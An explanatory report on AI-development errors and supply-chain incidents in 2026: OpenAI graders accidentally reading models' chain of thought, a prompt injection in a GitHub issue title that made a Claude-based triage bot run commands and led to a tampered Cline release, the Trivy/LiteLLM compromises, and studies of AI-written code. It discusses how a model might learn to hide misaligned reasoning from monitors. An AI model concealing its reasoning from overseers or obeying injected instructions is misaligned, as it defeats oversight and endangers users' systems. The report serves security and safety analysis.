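OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when training puts pressure on a chain of thought. The system scanned past training runs and found that some graders had been able to read the models' reasoning, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The error therefore went unnoticed until after each affected run had ended. Redwood Research does not say when the error began.

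The error affected more than one released model. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research also refers to a GPT-5.4 Instant, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) states that no model has that name, so it may be a label for a version that OpenAI did not release under that name.

The detection system is also the main change OpenAI made, since it can be used on new training runs. It suits this kind of fault better than a small manual inspection because, with 1.5% of episodes exposed, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 22% of the time.

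OpenAI then investigated whether the error had made its models' reasoning less useful to monitors, and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. It had three kinds of evidence:

- Graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same rewards as graders that could not. The two agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly.
- OpenAI's monitorability score, which measures how useful a model's reasoning is to a monitor, stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. For the model that Redwood Research calls GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
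- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning and looked for changes in several of its properties, such as how confident it sounded. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than the error had in any released model, and the amounts of training it tried were not enough to change the properties it examined.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. It judged that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. OpenAI had shown Redwood a draft before publication and added answers to Redwood's most important questions.

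### What OpenAI's tests could not detect

The comparison between graders would miss a small effect. Redwood Research thinks it plausible that two graders that can't see the reasoning, given slightly different prompts, would disagree on 3% of episodes. If seeing the reasoning changed a grader's verdict in 1% of episodes, the effect could easily go unnoticed among those disagreements.

A small effect could still matter because these training runs are so large. OpenAI does not publish the size of its runs, but Redwood Research roughly guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's involved ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the faulty grader scored 1.5% of them, and the reasoning changed its score 1% of the time, the changed scores would have affected training on 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more training than in almost any published study of how quickly models learn to hide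 their reasoning.

The monitorability score would also barely register a change in something that a model rarely writes. In a hypothetical example from Redwood Research, the model mentions a misaligned desire for power in 0.1% of the exposed episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. Out of every million training episodes, 15,000 would go to the faulty grader, and 15 of those would mention the desire. (Redwood Research puts the combined share ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire while still having it, and the rest of its reasoning and its score would stay the same.

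OpenAI's staff told Redwood Research that they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough of the model's reasoning during training to know that it contained no such passages. Redwood Research estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the error had suppressed signs of power-seeking or something similarly worrying.

Even in that case, the reasoning would probably still reveal most attempts to do damage, because the model would have to think through what it was doing. But people would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. That loss is serious for a company deciding whether its training methods are safe, but less so for a monitor trying to stop a particular attack.

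In OpenAI's deliberate experiments, a comparable amount of grading did not change the properties that OpenAI examined. This reduces the uncertainty, but some remains because a model might learn to drop a rare confession faster than it learns to sound more confident. Redwood Research asked for experiments on properties closer to the ones it worries about.

Confidence in the result also depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. Redwood Research found the case reasonable if OpenAI's unsupported statements were true, but "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed the company had selected its evidence to reassure people. It also warned against focusing too much on this one mistake. A model's reasoning can become misleading because the developer trained the model on an older model's outputs, or because training on answers also affects the reasoning. Either could matter more than exposing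 the reasoning to a grader in 1.5% of episodes.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning reflected its subsequent behaviour well. It also noticed that the model tended to reason about how its output would be graded, which people can spot more easily when the reasoning is readable.

### The code behind the errors

Neither Anthropic's descriptions of its errors nor Redwood Research's account of OpenAI's errors says that an AI assistant wrote the faulty code. Anthropic was using Claude heavily for coding, including in work on model training, so an assistant might have written some of it. Engineers could also have made the mistakes unaided. The errors therefore show what faulty training code can do, but they are not evidence that AI caused the faults.

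One missing line of code can expose a model's reasoning to a grader. The grader needs a record of what the model did, and the simplest way to provide one is to send the whole transcript. If the transcript includes the reasoning, the code must remove it first. When that step is missing, the program still runs, the rewards look sensible and the model improves, so no ordinary software test fails.

Redwood Research predicts that such faults will become more common as companies hand more AI development over to AI. It thinks current models mainly try to do well in ways that training might check, and that they seem likely to miss a problem like this one. But AI can also help find these faults, as it did with the errors in benchmarks.

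A single error affected at least four models because Anthropic reused the faulty code or its effects. After the code is repaired, a later model that learns from an affected model's reasoning may still pick up the same omissions, even if no grader ever sees the later model's own reasoning.

The code that selects which text a grader receives has no risk tier because it follows fixed rules, like the alert code in the hiring example. A preference model is an AI system, but Annex III does not list scoring another model's training attempts as a high-risk use. Capability thresholds, such as the ones Anthropic applied to Opus 4.6, cover only the trained model.

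Like the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, the risk update on Mythos Preview covers misaligned actions, and Anthropic explicitly left out "honest mistakes". If Claude had accidentally written the line that exposed the reasoning, the update's analysis would not have covered that mistake, even though the mistake could have weakened some of the evidence it depends on.

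## The Cline issue-sorting bot and the compromised release

The training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI were accidents. In February 2026, somebody deliberately released an altered version of the coding assistant Cline, probably after taking control of an AI bot that Cline's makers used to sort bug reports.

Cline is an open-source program with more than five million installations, and its developers work in public on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 21 December 2025, they added a bot there that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to read each new bug report and write a first response. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Khan (2026) describes finding a serious flaw in the bot's setup within days. Khan reported it privately on 1 January 2026, then sent more emails and messaged Cline's chief executive. Nobody at Cline replied, and Khan published the flaw on 9 February.

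Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing the keys it used to publish new versions. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold Cline keys that still worked. Khan told Cline, which answered on 11 February that it had replaced every publishing key and that an audit had found no unauthorized releases.

The audit was right about past releases, but one stolen key still worked. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that staff had deleted the wrong key for npm, the public registry from which developers download the command-line version of Cline. They then saw no active keys on an npm page, but that page did not list the exposed key. As with the hiring company's alert, the result looked clean because the records were incomplete. Trying to log in with the exposed key would have been a better test.

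At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that key to publish an altered version of Cline, 2.3.0. Cline released a clean version at 11:23, about eight hours later, and deprecated the altered one at 11:30.

### What the altered version did

The altered version contained one new instruction, which made the installer add OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on its user's computer. Cline's own program was identical to the previous release, according to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of Cline's security advisory. The advisory rates the incident as low severity and lists Cline's extensions for code editors as unaffected. Cline found no evidence that anyone's data had been exposed, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026).

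Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that developers downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times. That is close to Cline's normal download rate. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the incident, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. People were already fetching the newest version, so the attacker did not have to persuade anyone to install it.

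Security companies disagreed about the danger. Likhith considered secretly installing OpenClaw particularly dangerous, because it has broad access to a computer and can keep running after the user removes Cline. Plate thought the release was more like a prank, since it never started OpenClaw's background service. Plate's view fits the known effects better, but the attacker could have installed a harmful program instead.

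An outside monitor run by Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. If downloads came at a steady rate, about 97% of them happened after the alert. Most developers who updated Cline that morning had no connection to the monitor.

### How a bug report could reach the publishing keys

The flaw depended on prompt injection, which means planting instructions for an AI model in text it will read. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a bug report, and the bot received the report's title as part of its instructions. The bot could also run commands on the machine it ran on, so a stranger could use a title to get it to run a program they chose.

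The bot's account could only read Cline's code and write in the bug reports, so controlling the bot did not give the stranger the publishing keys. But the bot shared temporary storage with the process that built a test version of Cline every night. That process loaded files from the storage as if only trusted jobs had put them there. Someone who controlled the bot could replace those files and take control of the nightly process.

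The nightly process held keys for npm and two editor extension stores. Cline might have limited the damage by giving test versions separate keys with fewer permissions. However, the stores issue keys per publisher and npm issues them per package, so Cline's nightly keys could also publish the versions that ordinary users install.

The bot saved the maintainers time, the shared storage made builds faster, and publishing everything under one name was simple. Each arrangement was fairly common, but together they let a stranger's text affect a process that supplied software to millions of people.

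### How firmly the evidence ties the release to the bot

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) provides the best evidence, a deleted bug report that Bargury recovered from a public archive. An unknown user filed the report on 28 January, twelve days before Khan published the flaw, and put an instruction for the bot in its title. Khan had tested the flaw on a public copy of Cline's project, and Bargury thinks the attacker found those tests and copied them. Khan denies testing on Cline's real project.

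Khan also noticed strange failures in the nightly process between 31 January and 3 February. They showed the same traces that a known tool for tampering with shared storage leaves. The bug report came first, followed by the failures, the anonymous email and then the release, an order consistent with tampering.

None of this directly shows that the key was stolen through the bot. Bargury could not recover the program that the bug report told the bot to run. Khan called the bot the most obvious way in, but wrote that it was unclear whether the attacker had used it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) likewise treats the exact method of theft as publicly unconfirmed. Cline's account explains how an attacker could get from the bot to the keys, but says only that "a third party" published the release.

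It is also uncertain whether the same person carried out both the theft and the release. Bargury's report attributes both to one user with high confidence, but the working notes behind it, published as *Claude Code transcript* (2026), list this as an open question. The release came 20 days after the bug report, which left time for someone else to obtain the key. The Hacker News (2026) overstated the evidence by reporting that the attack Khan described was exactly what had happened. The bot was probably the entry point, regardless of who published the release.

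No one has shown that AI-written code caused the incident. The fault was in how Cline's maintainers configured the bot and connected it to the release process. But AI was probably involved more directly than in the benchmark and training errors, because an AI system appears to have carried out an attacker's instructions.

The known damage also did not affect the oversight of any high-risk system, though it could have. Khan points out that editor extensions run with all their user's permissions and often have access to source code and passwords. If the company selling hiring software had installed a hostile version of Cline, that version could have changed the code that records rejected applicants.

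### A harmless task in a dangerous position

Sorting messages is a typical low-risk task. Under the EU AI Act, the bot's intended purpose would be to sort and answer bug reports, which is not one of the high-risk uses in Annex III. This work resembles booking interviews, a narrow procedural task that the Act can exempt from the high-risk category even in hiring. At most, Cline might have had to tell people that they were reading an AI's reply.

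Sorting models into capability tiers would not have revealed the problem either, because Claude Opus 4.5 would be in the same tier whether it suggested labels for bug reports or ran commands beside a release process.

Four hypothetical bots with the same model and the same purpose show what the tiers leave out.

| What the bot can do | What a hostile bug report could achieve |
|---|---|
| Suggest a label for a person to approve | A wrong suggestion |
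| Add labels and post replies by itself | Misleading replies in public |
| Run commands on a separate machine | Theft of the key that pays for the bot's use of the model |
| Run commands on a machine that shares storage with the release process | An altered release for every user |

The second and third bots differ in their permissions (what each can do itself), while the third and fourth differ in their position (which other systems rely on things the bot can change). A tier based on purpose reflects neither difference, so all four bots get the same classification.

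A tool's connections to other systems are easier to overlook than its permissions. A reviewer who read the permissions of the Cline bot's account would have found little to worry about, because the bot could not change the code or publish anything. To find the risk, the reviewer would also have had to check which other jobs loaded files from the bot's storage. The EU's draft guidelines on AI systems that work together would not cover this connection, because neither the bot nor the release process made a decision about a person.

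### The repairs

Cline removed the bot and stopped loading files from shared storage during releases. It eventually deleted the right key and began publishing to npm with credentials that the release system obtains for a single job and that expire soon afterwards. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) adds that Cline introduced checks on key replacement, commissioned outside security audits and set deadlines for answering reports of flaws.

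Short-lived credentials alone would probably not have prevented the attack, although grith, which is developing a security product for AI agents, says they would have. Likhith found that Cline's earlier legitimate releases had already used them, and Plate found that Cline had apparently left the old method switched on. The new credentials could not help while npm still accepted the old key.

Short-lived credentials also give less protection if an attacker controls the release process, because the attacker can publish while the credential is valid. Removing the shared storage dealt with that part of the problem. npm's system can also have its own faults. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes one from October.

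Users can partly protect themselves by waiting before they install any new version. Likhith recommends waiting two days, since people usually discover attacks like this one within the first day. Anyone who had followed that advice would have avoided version 2.3.0.

### Whether access control would have been enough

Many security specialists would call this an ordinary security failure. The principle of least privilege holds that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Superagent (2026), a security company, notes that the principle is fifty years old and that a bot that reads bug reports and writes comments doesn't need to run commands. A reader commenting on LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) argues that the fault is in the software around the model, because even a program that only repeats its input would be dangerous if other software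 used its output to trigger sensitive actions.

This view has a good precedent. In December 2024, attackers exploited a badly configured build system to publish malicious versions of Ultralytics, an AI software package. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) finds the same structure in the Ultralytics and Cline attacks, except that the Ultralytics attackers got in with code rather than plain language. Snyk, a security company, is a partner of Cline, but Khan also considers the individual techniques well known.

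The objection is right about the remedy, which does not depend on the bot's risk tier. Cline could have stopped the attack by taking away the bot's ability to run commands, or by keeping its storage separate from the release process. Deleting the right key would have prevented the release even after the theft. Moving the bot to a higher tier might have led Cline to measure how accurately the bot sorted bug reports, which would not have protected the publishing keys.

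However, setting the right permissions requires knowing how language models fail. Conventional programs can often keep instructions separate from the data they process. A language model receives both as text, and nobody has found a reliable way to make it follow only legitimate instructions. In Khan's tests on a copy of Cline's project, Claude ran the planted command every time. In July, eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reported on a demonstration against Claude Code that showed the problem still existed.

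An engineer who thinks of the bot as a sorting program may therefore give it permissions that would be safe for such a program. It is more accurate to assume that anyone who can write to the bot can use all its permissions. Snyk describes a similar problem with existing defences, in that a scanner for prompt injection will not detect tampering with shared storage, and a guide to securing build systems may not cover plain language as a means of attack.

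The objection also does not settle who has to check the permissions. The EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 apply to high-risk systems, so they would not have required Cline to examine its bot. Other security rules might, and may be a better place for such a duty. The incident shows that a correct low-risk classification would have given nobody a reason to check the permissions. There is no sign that Cline consulted a risk tier when it set up the bot, so the incident is not evidence that a low classification made anyone careless.

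Three questions would have been more useful than a higher tier: who can send text to the system, what it can do, and which other systems use the things it can change. Answering them would take a few minutes for most sorting bots and lead to no further work, but for Cline's bot, an honest answer to the last question would have included the release process.

Such questions help only if someone answers them and acts on the answers. Cline was already advertising its compliance with SOC 2, a widely used standard for auditing a company's security controls, when it left Khan's first report unanswered for 39 days.

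## The Trivy security scanner and the LiteLLM compromise

A month after the altered Cline release, criminals used Trivy, a conventional security tool, to reach LiteLLM, a library that many AI products depend on. Trivy is an open-source program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM lets a program use AI models from different companies through one interface. Both were part of the software supply chains of thousands of organisations. A software supply chain is all the tools, libraries and services that go into making a piece of software.

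### From the scanner to the library

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfigured part of Trivy's automated build system and stole a powerful access key. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its keys. According to its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), it missed some, so the attackers kept part of their access. Cline's maintainers had made much the same mistake a few weeks earlier.

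On 19 March, the attackers used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected nearly all the existing version labels of a component that runs Trivy on GitHub to malicious code, so organisations received it even if they had not chosen to update. The code copied passwords and keys from the machine it ran on, then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

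Aqua Security contained the attack after about three hours, but some people could have received the malicious component until the next morning. On 22 March, the attackers got back in and published two more malicious versions. The software company Docker warned people who had downloaded certain copies of Trivy from its site as late as 23 March (*Trivy supply chain compromise*, 2026).

LiteLLM's developers were among those who ran a malicious version of Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's two leaders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), gives three reasons this was so damaging: their build system ran every step in one shared environment, that environment held permanent keys for publishing LiteLLM, and the system fetched Trivy without specifying a version. The scanner could therefore read the keys.

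On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which developers download Python packages. These versions also searched for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. Keys stolen through Trivy also led to malicious versions of a second Python package, telnyx.

### Downloads and discovery

Developers and their automated systems install LiteLLM about 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). They downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. The number of victims is probably much lower, since one automated system can install the same package many times a day.

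LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the incident lasted about 40 minutes, while PyPI counts 2 hours and 32 minutes from the upload to when it blocked the packages. The total of 119,000 downloads fits PyPI's figure better. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would be only 68,000 installs in 40 minutes, even if all of them fetched the newest version. In 152 minutes there would be about 258,000. The 119,000 downloads are 46% of that, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs take whatever version is newest.

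People noticed the malware because a programming mistake made it keep starting new processes until the machine crashed. Trend Micro (2026), a security company, thinks the theft would otherwise have gone on unnoticed. Callum McMahon, who reported the malware to PyPI, had used Claude to confirm that the package was malicious (Willison, 2026).

### The victims

One confirmed victim of the LiteLLM compromise is Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. An extortion group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the data included customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. These claims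 all concern copied data, but an attacker who altered training data could have affected the models that developers trained on it.

CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attackers obtained a key to the European Commission's cloud accounts on 19 March through a malicious version of Trivy, which the Commission had received as a normal update. The Commission's security staff received their first alerts five days later. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names and email addresses, relating to the websites of up to 71 clients. Another extortion group published the data.

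On 2 July, the FBI attributed the attacks on Trivy, LiteLLM and several other tools to a criminal group called TeamPCP. In *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), the FBI warns organisations to treat the stolen credentials as a lasting risk because other criminals are likely to use them. Australian police charged two men on 26 August over their alleged membership of the group (Martin, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, 2026). Police estimate that the whole campaign enabled the theft of more than 500,000 credentials and may have compromised more than 1,000 organisations (iTnews, *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*, 2026).

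The campaign grew because many of the victims made software for other developers. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg, who described a cycle in which the group uses each compromised tool to get the credentials of people who write other tools.

### Why the attackers got in through a scanner

A vulnerability scanner has to read the software it checks, so teams give it access. They often run it as part of the release process so it can stop a bad release. Both choices are sensible, but in LiteLLM's case they gave the scanner access to publishing keys it did not need.

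LiteLLM's developers were more careful with their product than with Trivy, the scanner that checked it. Their official Docker image, a ready-made package for running LiteLLM on a server, used fixed versions of its components, and customers who ran it were unaffected. The developers did not set a fixed version for Trivy. They could have done so and still received new vulnerability entries, because Trivy downloads its list of vulnerabilities separately from the program.

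Testing the scanner would not have revealed the problem. The malicious version of Trivy would probably have detected known vulnerabilities in test software as well as the legitimate version did.

Software that oversees AI systems can have similar access, because monitoring code has to read the monitored system's logs. Many companies send all their requests to AI models through LiteLLM and record them there. The public code of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, also uses LiteLLM to contact the models it tests. The malicious versions of LiteLLM stole credentials, but an attacker with the same access could have deleted log entries or changed models' answers before they reached a scoring program. There is no sign that either happened.

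### Whether AI was involved

The incident came from failures in how people replaced keys, set permissions and chose versions, not from any use of AI. Trivy checks software against a list of known vulnerabilities and LiteLLM passes requests to language models, so neither would normally count as an AI system under the EU AI Act or fall into one of its risk tiers.

Some early reports blamed an AI bot for the first theft. StepSecurity (2026) wrote that an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw stole the Trivy key in February, and Robert (2026) counts Trivy among seven major projects that the bot attacked that month. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), by Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security company Wiz, instead attributes the theft to a different GitHub account and cites Aqua Security's finding that the bot behaved differently from the thief. Even if the bot had stolen the key, an attacker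 using AI as a weapon is a separate problem from a low-risk tool weakening a check.

The incident is evidence about dependence on shared tools. It is relevant to coding assistants because they are also shared tools and often have access to the same kinds of keys.

### Earlier attacks through trusted software

In his Turing Award lecture in 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how to hide a flaw in a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Thompson's altered compiler would add a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. It would also recognise the compiler's own source code and add both changes to every new copy of the compiler. Thompson could then delete the changes from the source code. Anyone who read the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong, but the login program would still accept the secret password.

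In 2020, attackers altered Orion, a network-monitoring program made by SolarWinds, while the company's build system was compiling it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered version. The security company FireEye found the malicious code while investigating a break-in at its own company, which it had noticed because someone had registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account.

The attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools in most versions of Linux, took more patience. Someone spent about two years earning the trust of its maintainer before adding a back door in 2024. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the back door while investigating why remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual.

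The LiteLLM attackers also avoided changing the source code that a reviewer would read on GitHub. They uploaded their packages directly to PyPI instead. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) warns about this kind of mismatch between a project's source code and the package people install. As with XZ Utils, somebody discovered the attack by investigating a fault that a more careful attacker might have avoided.

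One defence against Thompson's attack is to use a second, independent compiler. David A. Wheeler showed how to rebuild a suspect compiler with it and check that the result is identical to the original. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways to escape detection. METR advised Anthropic to use several language models in its scans for a similar reason.

### Tracing components without risk tiers

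Supply-chain security starts from the assumption that any component can affect the product that contains it, however harmless it looks by itself. The basic precautions therefore apply to a compression library as much as to a login system. They also take little enough effort to apply widely, because they are mostly automated.

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the libraries in a product and, ideally, the libraries those depend on. After 24 March, a company with such an inventory could search it for the two malicious versions of LiteLLM. This was useful because some people had installed LiteLLM without choosing it, as part of another package such as a framework for building AI agents.

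But an inventory of LiteLLM's own components would not have included Trivy, because Trivy scanned the product but was not part of it. CERT-EU and the FBI advise organisations to also list the outside tools or services in their build systems. Aqua Security published guidance for Trivy's users on 20 March, four days before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. If the attackers already had LiteLLM's publishing keys by then, replacing the keys promptly would have made the stolen copies useless.

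#### Signed build records

A signed build record identifies the system that built a piece of software and the source code it used. The best-known standard for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Level 1 requires a record to exist, level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 also requires protections that stop builds from interfering with one another or accessing the signing keys. The levels rate the evidence about how software was built rather than the harm it could do, so a card game and a hospital alarm can both reach level 3.

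Build records could have exposed the malicious LiteLLM packages because the attackers bypassed the company's build system. A user who accepted only packages with a record from that system would have rejected them. The malicious version of Trivy would have been harder to catch this way. The attackers used Trivy's own release system to build it, so a record naming that system would have been accurate.

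McCarthy describes a case in TeamPCP's campaign where malicious code had genuine SLSA level 3 records. The group had taken control inside the release process, which then issued valid records for the code it built. Some people mistakenly said that the group had forged the records.

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, had a related problem because its projects could use GitHub components from any "verified creator". Verification established who published a component, which was little help once attackers controlled a publisher's account. The foundation disabled all components from verified creators while it investigated, according to its *Trivy Security Incident*.

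#### Pinned versions and waiting periods

Pinning means specifying which version of a component to use. The strongest form identifies the component by a hash, a code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters them. People who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM were safe. For Trivy's GitHub component, pinning to a version label usually failed because the attackers had moved the labels to malicious versions. Pinning to the hash of a clean version worked.

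Pinning protects people only if the version they choose is safe. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) points out that one of the attackers' changes to Trivy's release process looked like a recommended security improvement but used a hash to pin a component to malicious code.

Waiting before installing a new version would have protected users here, as it would have protected Cline's users. PyPI gives three days as an example and the FBI gives seven, and either would have been long enough. Aqua Security's commercial product adopts changes from the open-source Trivy only after a delay and a security review, and the company found no sign that the attack had reached the product.

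Waiting can also delay urgent fixes, so PyPI recommends exempting security updates. Waiting works partly because other people don't wait. The LiteLLM malware was discovered after it crashed a user's machine. If everyone had waited three days, that might have happened three days later, though researchers who scan new packages might still have found the malware sooner.

Automated distribution removes this delay. Homebrew, a service that supplies programs for Mac and Linux computers, added the malicious version of Trivy without human review. BoostSecurity found that a bot proposed the update, and Homebrew's system tested it on six platforms and accepted it about 90 minutes later. The tests checked little more than whether the program ran.

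#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of these practices compulsory for companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. A manufacturer must take due care when it uses third-party components, including open-source ones. It must also list at least its product's direct dependencies, and report any vulnerability it finds in a component to that component's maintainer. These duties apply from 11 December 2027.

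The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, almost six months after the LiteLLM compromise. If a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more details within 72 hours.

The Act sorts some products into classes, such as "important" and "critical", but the class mainly determines how a manufacturer has to prove that it complies. The duties on components and reporting apply regardless of class. So even a company that makes an ordinary product has to check the third-party components it uses, which the EU AI Act requires mainly of companies with high-risk systems.

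The compulsory inventory covers what is in the product, so a manufacturer can leave out the scanner that checked the code and the coding assistant that wrote it. The Act also generally excludes software that customers use only through a website, and this might exclude the ranking software in the hiring example.

### Origin and correctness

These measures help people establish where software came from and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it works properly. In the hiring example, an inventory would correctly list the libraries that the faulty logging code uses, and a signed record would correctly name the company's build system. Pinning would ensure that every server ran the same faulty code. Waiting a week before installing the code would help only if somebody tested it during that week.

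Build records also tend to start with a project's source code, which is too late to show whether AI wrote it. If an engineer accepts a script from a coding assistant, the project's history may list only the engineer as the author. Some coding agents add a note to the changes they make, but SLSA's build levels do not require one.

Recording which assistant wrote which code would still be worthwhile. If researchers found that a particular model often leaves out error handling, a company could look up the code that model had written and review it, much as LiteLLM's users could search for the malicious versions. The company would still have to test that code to find out which scripts were wrong. Signed records also can't replace tool qualification, the evidence that some safety standards require before developers can rely on a tool for a given job.

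An honest mistake can be harder to detect than an attack. Security software can look for warning signs like those in the malicious LiteLLM packages, which contacted an unfamiliar server, collected passwords that the library had no use for, and differed from the public source code. A logging script that mistakenly omits some applicants shows none of these signs, and its fault would not be among the known vulnerabilities that a scanner searches for.

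## Studies of AI-written code and of the people who review it

Supply-chain checks are not meant to catch accidental mistakes, so companies depend on ordinary tests and human reviewers to find them. Researchers have counted the faults that AI-written code introduces into real projects and measured how closely people review such code. Most of this research covers software in general, so it applies to evaluation harnesses and monitors only by inference.

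### Faults that stay in the code

AI coding tools often leave identifying marks on the changes they make, such as the tool's own account or email address, or a line that names the tool as co-author. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used these marks to find about 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) by GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin in 6,299 fairly popular public projects on GitHub.

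For each commit, the researchers examined the code before and after the change with static analysis, which searches for known bad patterns without running the code. They attributed an issue to the commit only if the issue was new and on a line that the commit had changed. Then they checked whether the issue was still in the project's latest version.

The researchers found 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells (flaws that make code harder to understand and maintain), 6.0% were errors that could make a program fail, and 4.7% were security weaknesses. Only about 9% of commits introduced any issue, but those commits averaged 17.5 issues each. Of the issues they could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code.

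About 23% of issues more than nine months old had survived, compared with 21% of those less than three months old. The similar rates may mean that developers remove most issues soon after they appear and then leave the rest. But the two groups contain different code, and the count treats an issue as removed if somebody deleted the whole file.

In the same commits, AI removed slightly more code smells than it added, but it added about 1.5 times as many security issues as it removed. The counts are approximate, because a manual check of 99 reported issues found that about 86% were real.

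The most common single issue, found in 41,374 places, was AI-written code that caught every possible error in the same way. In one example, Claude Code wrote a function for the web-archiving program ArchiveBox that ignored any failure to load a data file. The project's developers fixed it within hours. A programmer may have a good reason to write code like this, since a payment system should not crash because it failed to save a log entry. But a logging script that ignores every error may lose records without alerting anyone whenever its storage is busy. This could produce the same gap as the hypothetical logging code that dropped 10% of its records.

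Liu and colleagues also describe a fault that GitHub Copilot introduced into a script that tests frame rates in librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras. Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the script stopped with an error. A maintainer added the definition more than three weeks later. Here, unlike in the benchmark, training and supply-chain incidents, researchers traced a broken check to AI-written code. There is no sign that the broken script let a faulty product through.

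The mistake in librealsense was easy to notice once someone ran the script. The missing constant set how long the script should wait for a camera to start. If Copilot had defined it but made the value too small, the script might have run normally but measured a camera that was not ready.

### Comparisons with human-written code

Liu and colleagues had no human-written code for comparison, so these counts do not show that AI writes worse code than people do. They thought a reliable comparison would be hard to build, since developers can use AI without leaving a trace. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) finds that benchmark studies of security also typically examine AI-written code without a matched human sample.

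In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by taking their human-written code from before each project's first known use of AI. They identified AI-written code from comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and matched each piece with human-written code in the same project and programming language, preferring code of similar length from nearby folders.

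A security scanner raised fewer alerts overall for the AI-written code, at 10.04 per 1,000 lines compared with 13.56 for the human-written code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514 and 0.520. Results varied by language, and in C the AI-written code had more alerts.

Warnings about exception handling, the code that deals with errors, made up a larger share of the alerts for AI-written code. They included cases where a program detects an error and does nothing about it. The share was also larger for warnings about programs that copy outside text into a log without cleaning it, which can let someone forge entries.

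A type of warning can make up a larger share of the alerts in AI-written code without being more frequent per line. The AI-written code had 26% fewer alerts in total, so a warning type's share has to be at least 1.35 times as large before it becomes more frequent. The result is still consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding about ignored errors, even though the two groups identified AI-written code differently.

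AI-written code also needed more attention later. Mao and colleagues found little difference in the first week, but over 30 and 90 days developers returned to the AI-written code more often and changed more of it. A minority of the commits accounted for most of this extra work. A company that judges a coding assistant by the first week after code is written could therefore underestimate this work.

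Other comparisons reached different results. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 changes by coding agents with 2,275 by people, all accepted by Python projects. They traced each later bug fix back to the change that had introduced the faulty lines. The agents' changes led to bugs about as often as the human ones, or slightly less often. By contrast, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that AI-written code was simpler but had more high-severity security vulnerabilities.

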